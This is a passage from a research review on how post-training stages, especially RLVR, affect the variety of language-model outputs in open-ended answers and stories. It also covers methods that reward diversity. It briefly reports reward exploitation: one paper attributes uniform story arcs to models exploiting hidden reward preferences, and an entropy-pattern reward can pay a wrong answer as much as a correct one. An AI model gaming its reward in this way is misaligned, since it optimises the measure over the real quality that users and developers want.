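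Compared with ordinary training on the 32 examples, this raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.2% to 50.8% in medicine, from 42.6% to 47.0% in physics and from 47.4% to 53.4% in code. Ordinary training on 1,000 examples did better in medicine, at 56.7%, but worse in physics and code. The extra point is as large as the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong output with the preferred pattern gets the same reward as a correct one without it. All the questions had checkable answers.

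Most of the other methods have had little or no testing outside mathematics and code in these studies:

| Method | Tests outside mathematics and code |
|---|---|
| Plain bonus | None |
| Adaptive bonus | IFEval |
| Higher upper clipping limit | IFEval |
| Clip-Cov and KL-Cov | IFEval |
| KL penalty on low-entropy tokens | None reported beyond reasoning benchmarks |
| Less weight on positive advantages | IFEval |
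| Balanced entropy flow | None |
| Extra weight on unlikely tokens | None (its tool-using agents also solved AIME problems) |
| Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon | None |
| Entropy-pattern reward | Medicine and physics |

IFEval is the closest of these tests to everyday requests, but it checks only simple constraints. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the model satisfied 80.5% of IFEval prompts at least once in 64 attempts before GRPO training and 70.4% after it. All five entropy-preserving methods in their table scored slightly lower than GRPO.

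None of these studies measured how much a model's stories or advice varied across several responses to the same prompt. Jin and colleagues found that a model's responses were more varied when its entropy was higher, but they had trained it only on mathematics. High token entropy alone is not evidence of more varied stories or advice, because a model could keep its entropy high by changing the adjectives in a story while repeating the same plot.

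## Which stage of training removes variety from open-ended answers

The third premise of the case against RLVR is that its effects carry over to prompts without a checker. To test this, researchers need copies of one model saved before and after each training stage, because released chat models have usually gone through other kinds of training too. Few developers release such copies, so most of the evidence comes from the open Olmo and Tülu models.

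Earlier work attributed the loss of variety to preference training. Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied models at successive stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback and found that fine-tuning preserved the diversity of outputs and the reinforcement learning stage then lowered it, according to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026).

### Three routes from one base model

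*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They are the base model and 12 models derived from it by three training routes.

The Think lineage begins with fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek's R1, followed by preference training and RLVR. The Instruct lineage starts from the fine-tuned Think model, which is fine-tuned again on about 2.2 million examples without traces, from sources that include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and then also goes through preference training and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RLVR, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

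Karouzos and colleagues tested every model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, everyday requests, stories and questions on which people's values differ. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt, usually for 500 prompts per task, and deleted the reasoning traces before measuring anything.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. A separate model converts each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. If $e_i$ is the embedding of output i and there are K outputs, then

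$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 for two outputs with the same embedding and about 0 for unrelated ones, so D is the average distance between pairs. Suppose 8 of the 16 outputs are one text and 8 are another, unrelated text. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contain both texts, so D is 64/120, or 0.53. A second measure, the Vendi score, uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of different outputs, which would be 2 in this example.

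Of the other two measures, one counts distinct words and phrases, with a correction for length, and the other estimates whether the outputs contradict one another. Embeddings can miss contradictions because opposing statements, such as "leave your job" and "don't leave your job", share a topic.

On questions about contested values, the wording score rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09. The Think model used more varied wording to give much the same answer. Its answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, unlike those of the final Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions came from a range of opinions or from incoherence.

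### Where the variety went

The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR | Diversity kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

The figure of −38 for Instruct covers two rounds of fine-tuning. The first round also reduced variety by 62% in the Think lineage, so the second must have restored some of it, and fine-tuning can evidently increase variety too.

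These averages combine open-ended tasks with tasks that have a checkable answer. The picture changes when the tasks are separated:

| Task | Think: fine-tuning | Think: preference | Think: RLVR | Instruct: fine-tuning | Instruct: preference | Instruct: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 |
| WildBench, difficult user requests | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
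| PRISM, contested values | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

On the three open-ended tasks in the first rows, fine-tuning caused most of the diversity loss in both lineages. Instruct's large average loss at preference training comes mainly from other tasks, such as news summaries, where the loss fits the pattern Kirk and colleagues found. RLVR changed diversity on the open-ended tasks by between −2 and +9 points. If RLVR on mathematics and code strongly narrowed a model's advice, some of that narrowing should have appeared in these results.

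RLVR did narrow Instruct's answers to the mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 77% to 80%, but semantic diversity among the correct outputs fell from 0.137 to 0.074, so RLVR removed much of the variety in correct answers as well as some mistakes. In the same model, it had almost no effect on the variety of answers to requests without a checker.

The order of the stages complicates the comparison. Suppose that fine-tuning or RLVR alone would each remove two thirds of a model's variety, mostly the same two thirds. Whichever came first would account for most of the measured loss, and the other would seem to have little effect. Karouzos and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the Think lineage, which had little diversity left to lose when it reached RLVR. Earlier stages can also change how much RLVR improves benchmark scores. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025),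 reports that the same RLVR data produced better scores when training started from the preference-trained model than from the fine-tuned one.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's theoretical analysis finds that in an idealised version of GRPO, as under the natural policy gradient, correct outputs keep their relative probabilities, apart from random drift. This fits the small changes on open-ended tasks only loosely, since the theory concerns outputs that a reward can grade. The analysis also predicts that direct preference optimization (DPO), the form of preference training in the Olmo models, makes the preferred outputs more equally likely. The losses of variety measured at that stage seem to contradict this. One possible reason is that real preference data often mark one of two acceptable answers as worse, so training discourages acceptable answers.

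### RLVR with nothing before it

The problem of order doesn't apply to the RL-Zero models, because they still had all the base model's variety when RLVR began. They kept 93% of it on average. Those trained to follow instructions kept 99%, and those trained on code kept 88%.

However, RLVR may have left these models' variety intact because it changed them so little, so this result doesn't show what stronger RLVR training would do. The models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. On questions about contested values, a model judge preferred their answers to the base model's between 52% and 63% of the time, compared with 94% for Think.

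One of the six, a version that trained for longer on code, is harder to dismiss. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, on the first attempt, while the base model solved 1.6%. It still kept 98% of the base model's semantic diversity on everyday instructions and 97% on contested values. Part of the gain in code may be due to format, since another table in the same paper lists the base model at 18% on the same problems.

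The average also hides some large losses. On everyday instructions, three of the six models (the shorter-trained code model, the instruction-following model and the general model) lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's semantic diversity. The Vendi score for the same outputs fell only from 2.2 to between 2.0 and 2.1, so the true size of the loss is unclear, but RLVR alone can narrow open-ended answers. Puzzlingly, the longer-trained code model lost almost no diversity on these prompts, while the shorter-trained one lost 44%.

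### Answers without a reasoning trace

Reasoning before every answer might lead a model to the same safe reply each time, even if its weights still allowed many others. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each Think model's output with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer immediately.

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | 0.319 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
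| WildBench, difficult user requests | 0.335 | 0.173 | 0.181 |
| PRISM, contested values | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail, news summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum, one-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Suppressing the reasoning trace barely increased the variety of open-ended answers, and it made answers to harder requests worse, lowering the WildBench score from 4.6 to 1.4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it by turning reasoning off.

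Their own scores for summaries contradict their statement that variety did not recover on any task. Without a trace, the model's summaries of Reddit posts were almost as varied as the base model's. But a model judge preferred them to reference summaries only 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2% with the trace, so some of the recovered variety may be among bad summaries. The Think models had also learned to reason before every answer, so the empty section was an unfamiliar input that could have disrupted them.

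### Removed mistakes and lost alternatives

Diversity, like entropy, can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it produces fewer good alternatives. To separate the two on tasks with a checker, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity over all 16 outputs and then over only the correct ones.

The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct outputs by the fall among all outputs.

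| Task | Base: all outputs | Base: correct only | Instruct: all outputs | Instruct: correct only | Real narrowing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, simple constraints | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65 |
| MBPP, short programs | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62 |
| HumanEval, programs | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10 |

On IFEval, nearly all the lost variety was in valid answers. For example, a request to write about a city without commas has countless valid answers, and the trained model gave a much smaller range of them. On HumanEval, the base model's variety consisted mostly of programs that didn't work.

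The paper's own percentages are 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for three sets of mathematics problems, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. They presumably pool several models, but that doesn't explain the difference on MBPP, where the Think models' scores also give more than 60%. The HumanEval figure is probably too low, because diversity among correct outputs can be measured only for problems that a model solved at least twice. The base model did so mostly on easier problems, whose solutions may be similar to begin with.

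Diversity on open-ended tasks can't be split this way, but some of the base model's variety there was surely worthless. A base model asked about contested values may ramble or drift off the subject, and the judge's strong preference for the trained models suggests that much of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping. The IFEval results are a reason to doubt that all of it was worthless, because IFEval's prompts resemble ordinary requests and most of the variety lost there was among acceptable answers.

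### Fine-tuning or preference training?

Other studies from 2026 differ on which of the two earlier stages removes more variety, but in all of them RLVR adds little to the loss. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, sampled Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models 50 times on each of 100 open-ended requests. They report the average similarity between answers, which can be subtracted from 1 to give a distance like the one Karouzos and colleagues used. The two studies used different embedding models, so the absolute values aren't comparable.

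| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.210 | 0.178 | 0.169 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.188 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Tülu 3.1, 8B | 0.294 | 0.198 | 0.193 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.268 | 0.181 | 0.185 |

Fortier and colleagues emphasise that answers were already very similar after fine-tuning. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, all four fine-tuned models compared it to a river. But preference training also had a sizeable effect, removing about a third of the remaining distance between answers in the Tülu models. RLVR changed that distance by 5% at most. The researchers chose requests already known to produce similar answers, so answers may be more similar overall than in everyday use.

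This comparison leaves out the base models, so it can't show how much variety fine-tuning removed. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) included a base model in *I've Seen How This Goes*. They fed ten responses to the same prompt to a separate language model and measured how well it could predict the last from the earlier ones. Their score is high when a response remains hard to predict but reads as plausible text. For OLMo 2, an older model with 7 billion parameters, the score on general requests was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after fine-tuning, 0.286 after preference training and 0.281 after RLVR. The stages ranked in the same order on a second set of prompts.

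In other results, more of the loss occurred during preference training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, found the larger drop at this stage when a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continued the same story several times. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the effective number of next tokens in stories by OLMo 2 and found that the stage with the larger effect depended on the size of the model. In a separate comparison, two preference-training algorithms, DPO and PPO, reduced that number from 2.35 to 2.17 and 2.19 respectively. A version of DPO that runs in repeated rounds reduced it less.

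These results differ on whether fine-tuning or preference training removes more variety. RLVR has a more consistently small effect, but all these models come from one family of training recipes in which RLVR comes last. A developer who uses far more computation for RLVR could get a different result.

### Favourites that the base model already had

The large drop at fine-tuning partly reflects a change in how researchers prompt the model, from plain text to a chat format. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is e raised to the average token entropy and can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. It was typically two to five times lower in chat models than in their base models. A base model's branching factor also dropped quickly when they started its output with a few words typical of a chat model, such as "Sure".

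Fortier and colleagues found the same thing with metaphors. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river.

They then tested whether fine-tuning could create a favourite by training the same base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. When fine-tuning updated all the weights, 57% of the model's metaphors for time used a river. Adding a single example comparing time to a river raised the share to 90%. When they instead added one comparing time to a sandwich, the model never used the sandwich, and the river remained the most common comparison.

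On this evidence, a model's favourite answers come from pretraining, and fine-tuning reveals and strengthens them. Karouzos and colleagues put more weight on the fine-tuning data, because their two model lineages lost variety at different stages. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the base model may determine which answers a model favours and the fine-tuning data may determine how early it settles on them. Both lineages finished with about the same diversity, which suggests that broader data delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

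But the metaphor experiment was small. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich example five to seven times, the model did learn to use it. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, many from the same few models, and could easily repeat a phrase or an idea that often.

### Narrowing inherited from a teacher

RLVR may also reduce the variety of answers from a model that was never trained with a verifier. The Think lineage lost most of its variety during fine-tuning to imitate QwQ-32B and R1, and R1 had itself gone through RLVR. In a table of variety lost at each training stage, this loss appears under fine-tuning, even if it originated in the RLVR training of a model being imitated.

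Suppose a teacher once gave two kinds of advice equally often, and RLVR shifted the split to 90% and 10%. Fine-tuning data sampled from the teacher would have roughly the same 90/10 split. A student that matched the data perfectly would reproduce it, and its effective number of answers would be 1.4 instead of 2. The student would lose this variety even if its own training never rewarded correctness. Fortier and colleagues cite studies in which students inherited a teacher's lack of diversity and made it worse.

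None of these stage comparisons shows how much narrowing comes through this route. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the training data and the training method independently. The Think and Instruct data differ in their teachers, their sources and whether they include traces, and Instruct starts from a Think model. A direct test would be to have one teacher answer the same prompts before and after RLVR, then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers. If the copy trained on the post-RLVR answers gave less varied answers itself, the teacher's RLVR would be responsible for the difference.

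Fine-tuning can greatly reduce variety even without teachers trained with RLVR. OLMo 2 came out before R1 and still lost about a third of its score at fine-tuning in the test by Khoriaty and colleagues. The Tülu 3 models, which also predate R1, were somewhat more varied after fine-tuning than the Olmo 3 models. This fits the idea that reasoning teachers increase the loss, but the two families also differ in their base models and in the rest of their data.

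Imitating a reasoning model can even make a student model's reasoning more varied. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared fine-tuning on a public set of reasoning traces with reinforcement learning. Only fine-tuning raised the number of plausible next tokens above the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the Think models' reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so their results don't show whether the models generated several different answers in their reasoning before giving nearly the same final one.

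They advise developers who care about variety to distill from several teachers with different training, rather than from only one or two. This also applies to the 2026 models that combine many specialists into one. If a single specialist supervises all the open-ended requests, the student has only one teacher for them, even if many others taught it mathematics and code.

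## Creative writing: quality, variety and diversity rewards

The fourth premise of the case against RLVR is that its effects make open-ended answers worse. For stories, this could mean that each story is worse or that the stories are too much alike, and a model can have either fault without the other.

### Does reasoning make prose worse?

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on two writing tests and two mathematics tests. Model judges scored the writing.

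| Comparison | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 71.2 → 71.8 | 71.9 → 72.2 | 86.8 → 96.4 | 20.9 → 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct → Thinking | 78.2 → 79.1 | 79.8 → 80.4 | 88.2 → 97.5 | 24.6 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → R1 | 78.8 → 79.0 | 77.4 → 78.0 | 92.2 → 98.8 | 43.9 → 87.5 |

Reasoning raised WritingBench scores by about 1% or less, compared with 7% to 11% for MATH500.

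Only the first row compares a model with itself. This isolates the effect of writing a trace, but it can't show whether training damaged the weights, because the same weights produced both sets of answers. The other rows compare separately trained models. If heavy training in reasoning badly damaged prose, R1 should have scored below V3.1, although other differences between the two models could hide some damage.

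Liu and colleagues then used a Claude model to label the contents of the reasoning traces. On mathematics, the models often checked their answers and backtracked, and this helped. On writing, they mostly planned and hardly ever checked or backtracked. R1's trace for the goldfish poem is an example of this planning.

To test whether revision would help, the researchers built traces that included it. One model wrote a draft, a second criticised it against a list of criteria, and the first rephrased the criticism as its own thoughts and rewrote the draft. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 3,000 such examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a judge comparing each answer with a good reference. Each passage of reflection also earned a reward of +1 if it identified a real problem and proposed a suitable fix that the final answer carried out, and −1 otherwise.

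The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 80.7 after fine-tuning and to 83.8 after reinforcement learning. Ordinary distillation reached 78.8, so most of the first gain did not depend on revision. Without the reward for reflection, the final score was 82.2. Revision therefore seems to help writing, but only by a few points.

Model judges may miss faults that a skilled reader would notice. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf judges consistently underrate expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. A judge with that bias could easily overlook a decline from good prose to prose that is only fluent.

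In January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about user feedback that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes his reply that the company "just screwed that up". He said it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He blamed "limited bandwidth", as Wilkins also reports in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*.

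Altman explained the decline as a matter of priorities. He did not say that training on checkable problems had damaged the model's prose, and he added that even models built for coding should write well. A company that spends less on writing data and on checking prose may release a model that writes worse, whatever algorithm it uses. The episode is evidence that a leading model's writing can get worse while its reasoning improves, but not that RLVR was the cause.

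### Better stories, but fewer kinds

In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after full training, with or without reasoning traces. Yet a model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

The models trained only with RLVR, which included no reward for good stories, kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won about half of their comparisons with it. The full training made the stories better but also more alike. However, the base model is a weak baseline because it was not trained to follow requests.

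As with answers about contested values, the stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20).

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues examined what becomes uniform in models' stories. They gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model the openings of human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and compared the continuations with the originals. For the *New Yorker* stories, a classifier found conflict in about 20% of the human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the originals, 13% of the base model's continuations and 45% of the final model's. Training therefore reduced conflict and emotion from above the human level to below it.

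Variation in style followed a similar course. The base model's style varied 6.03 times as much as that of the human stories. This ratio fell to 0.84 after fine-tuning and 0.49 after preference training, and was 0.52 after RLVR. The final model also used much the same style to continue a *New Yorker* story as it did for one from a free self-publishing site. The study did not test whether readers found these continuations dull.

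Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, generated 20,000 stories with four current models and five prompts. At least one of just 11 words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians were very common. The 11 words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, but they do occur in preference data that the developers of all four models probably used. Preference training is therefore a much more likely cause of this repetition than rewards from a program that checks mathematics.

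### Stories with and without thinking

D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories by amateur writers on Reddit. A judge read a reference story and two others, all written for the same prompt, and chose the one whose themes, events and outcome were closer to the reference. When one of the two came from the same model as the reference, the judge chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most of the current models tested, compared with 50% expected by chance. When a person wrote the reference, the judge chose another person's story only 30.8% of the time.

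Comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models gave mixed results. Qwen3's stories matched one another in 89.8% of comparisons with thinking on and 83.5% with thinking off. For OLMo 3.1, the paper states that the thinking version was less repetitive but gives the figures as "93.5 vs 89.8", which would mean it was more repetitive if the order is the same as for Qwen3. The direction is therefore unclear. The two OLMo versions were also trained differently, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the thinking trace in either case.

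D K and Hatzel conclude that reasoning has at most a mild effect, which varies by model. The Olmo 3 study also found a small effect. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning trace, the semantic diversity of stories rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 that had been lost relative to the base model.

### One reader or many

A single bedtime story, like the dinner recipe mentioned earlier, is no worse for resembling a stranger's. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how teachers notice the repetition when they read many texts written from the same prompt, even though each text may seem compelling and original at first. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 continued the opening of a short Kafka story 100 times, and elements such as a bakery recurred.

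As a rough estimate, if the Olmo 3 figures counted equally likely plots, two people who used the same prompt would get the same plot 14% of the time from the base model (1/6.9) and 38% of the time from the trained models (1/2.6).

A single user can also need variety, for example to choose among ten plot ideas. But for some requests, variety is a fault. Every user who asks for the sum of the primes below 20 should get 77, although a teacher might like to see several ways of reaching it. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore defines a different kind of variety for each type of task. Judges that used these definitions agreed with human ratings more closely (a correlation of 0.93) than embeddings (0.81) or vocabulary counts (0.67) did. The same definitions can guide sampling, so a model varies its answers only where variety is useful.

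The concern about many users grows if different companies' models also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that they do, and that this threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that example. They grouped the metaphors in several ways, including by what each one compares time to, and the results contradicted the description of two clusters. They also object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers about time, even from very different writers, will be more alike than an answer about time and one about tax. A fairer comparison removes much of the reported sameness, but not all of it, and they leave open whether the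 hivemind is real.

### A reward for being different

Like a checking program, a reward model that scores each story separately does not reward variety. Diversity rewards do so by making an output's reward depend on the other outputs in its group. Unlike an entropy bonus, they can target differences in meaning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced one such method, DARLING. A trained classifier decides whether two outputs to the same prompt say essentially the same thing. The diversity of output i in a group of n is the share of the others that differ from it, and DARLING multiplies this by the output's quality score, $q_i$:

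$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(i,j)$$

Here d(i, j) is 1 if the classifier considers the two outputs different and 0 if it considers them equivalent.

In the paper's example, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two depend on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two differ from those and from each other. A joke's diversity is the fraction of the other three jokes it differs from, so each bug joke has a diversity of 2/3 and each of the others has a diversity of 1. The quality scores below are invented. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, and it isn't divided by the standard deviation.

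| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bug joke | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Second bug joke | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Fourth joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

If the reward measured only quality, training would reinforce both bug jokes and discourage the others. DARLING reinforces only the third joke, which is fairly good and unlike the rest. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, an original joke with a quality of 0.1 would get a reward of only 0.1.

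The same formula can affect problems with a checkable answer. Suppose all eight outputs to the primes question are correct, but seven add the primes in order and one pairs them off. Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from this group. If the classifier treats the two methods as different, each common solution receives a reward of 1/7 and the rare one receives 1, so training favours pairing off. It also discourages the seven other correct answers, which is harmful if the common method is more reliable. But in the paper's tests on competition mathematics, DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

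For open-ended tasks, the researchers trained two Llama assistants on 10,000 real user requests, using a reward model to score quality. They also tried a version of GRPO that gives extra reward to outputs that the model assigns a low probability.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, % | Creative-writing rating | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 31.9 | 636 | 5.28 |
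| GRPO | 48.7 | 659 | 2.08 |
| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely outputs | 45.6 | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, no further training | 44.6 | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3 | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO, extra reward for unlikely outputs | 69.5 | 1,346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4 | 1,531 | 4.26 |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half using only scores from a learned reward model, with no verifiable reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore make open-ended answers much less varied when it optimises for learned preferences. DARLING avoided this loss of variety and also scored higher on quality. It also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which could account for some of its advantage.

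In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and says no explanation is needed. Before DARLING training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but added several sentences of unwanted explanation each time. The paper counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, but they would be the same to a user who only wanted the name of a shop. Rewarding different reasons as variety may encourage verbosity as a side effect.

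### Missed criteria, genres and names

Variety can also increase without a reward for it. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from training in which a judge marks each output against a list of criteria. If none of the outputs meets a criterion, such as giving two characters distinct voices, the scores give no information about how to meet it. RISE-RL adds the most important of these missed criteria to the prompt as hints and samples again. It keeps the new outputs that score above the average of those sampled without hints, then trains the model to produce them from the original prompt. The method stops adding hints partway through training.

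After training with hints, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 71.0 on Creative Writing v3, up from 64.9. The same kind of training without hints produced a score six points lower. In a separate test of a 4-billion-parameter model, a judge rated sets of six stories and scored their variety 5.8% higher than before training. The gain was modest, but quality also rose. Higher entropy helped only for a time. The hints raised the larger model's token entropy from 0.9 to 3.5 during its training on writing. When the researchers left the hints on throughout, entropy stayed high and the writing score ended 2.8 points below its peak.

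Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, reward particular kinds of variety instead. Their method, DivLM, first trains a base model on fiction and restores part of its ability to follow instructions. It then applies GRPO to groups of ten stories, with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{quality}} & \text{if } R_{\text{quality}} < \tau \\ R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{diversity}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

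The quality score is the fraction of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no comments about the writing itself. Badly flawed stories get −1. With τ at 2/3, a story must pass at least two checks to earn any reward for variety, so the model can't gain by writing unusual nonsense. The diversity score averages scores for genre, tone, style and names.

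The name part of the score drops sharply when names repeat across stories. Suppose a story has two named characters, Elias, who also appears in four of the other nine stories, and Mara, who appears in none. On average, a name in this story recurs in 22% of the others. The score is (1 − 0.22) to the fifth power, or about 0.28, compared with 1 for a story whose names are all unique.

After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ten stories per prompt averaged about 3.4 of nine genres, up from 1.9. The share of complete stories rose from 73% to 98.5%. The average distance between the stories' embeddings rose from 42% to 76% of the distance between human stories. Human raters gave sets of DivLM stories 3.9 out of 5 for variety, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for two rival methods. DivLM scored 4.0 for quality, level with the better of the two rivals. The raters did not score the original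 model, so the evidence of improvement over it comes from automatic measures, several of which resemble the training reward.

### Different genres, the same emotional arc

A reward for variety increases only the kinds of variety it measures. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos replaced their four-part score with the distance between embeddings. The stories' embeddings were slightly further apart than with DivLM, but the score for varied style fell below the original model's (0.24 compared with 0.29), and the score for tone hardly changed.

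Researchers usually judge these methods by wording or embeddings. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two features of storytelling that such measures can miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both became more uniform even when training included techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to models exploiting hidden preferences in the reward, which training then amplifies.

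If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories that end in reconciliation, that ending can become more common in every genre. Rewarding different genres does not counter this, because a western and a ghost story can both end in reconciliation and still receive the full variety reward. DivLM's measure of tone would not detect the pattern either, because it records a story's overall mood and not how the mood changes. DARLING's classifier might, but only if it treats two stories with different characters and the same arc as equivalent.

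A separate reward for arcs would help with arcs, but the model's stories could still become alike in some other feature. Comparing them with human stories across many features, as *Narrative Flattening* does, would at least reveal more of what a reward misses.

### Variety from earlier training or from dice

Since much of the loss of diversity occurs during fine-tuning, some researchers try to prevent it there. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses annotations during fine-tuning to keep the range of meanings close to the base model's. In stories written by a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this prevented about 85% of the drop in semantic diversity that ordinary fine-tuning caused, without lowering scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

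Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, leave the model unchanged and prompt it to name the decisions that will shape a story, such as setting, main character and point of view. For each decision in turn, the model lists several options and an ordinary random number generator picks one. If the setting is ancient Rome, the options for the main character might include a gladiator and a senator. The model writes the story once all the choices are made.

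With thinking on in every model, this prompting method produced much more variety than ordinary sampling or the other prompting methods tested, in both creative writing and chat. The variety measure excluded answers whose quality fell below 95% of the model's usual average, so bad stories could not inflate it. When asked for horror stories set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote some in the second person, which it never did under the other methods. More capable models produced more varied answers, even though their token entropy was lower.

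These models can evidently write many stories that they rarely produce on their own. This resembles the Countdown results, in which a trained model could finish solutions it no longer started. It also qualifies Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that users can't recover lost variety after training.

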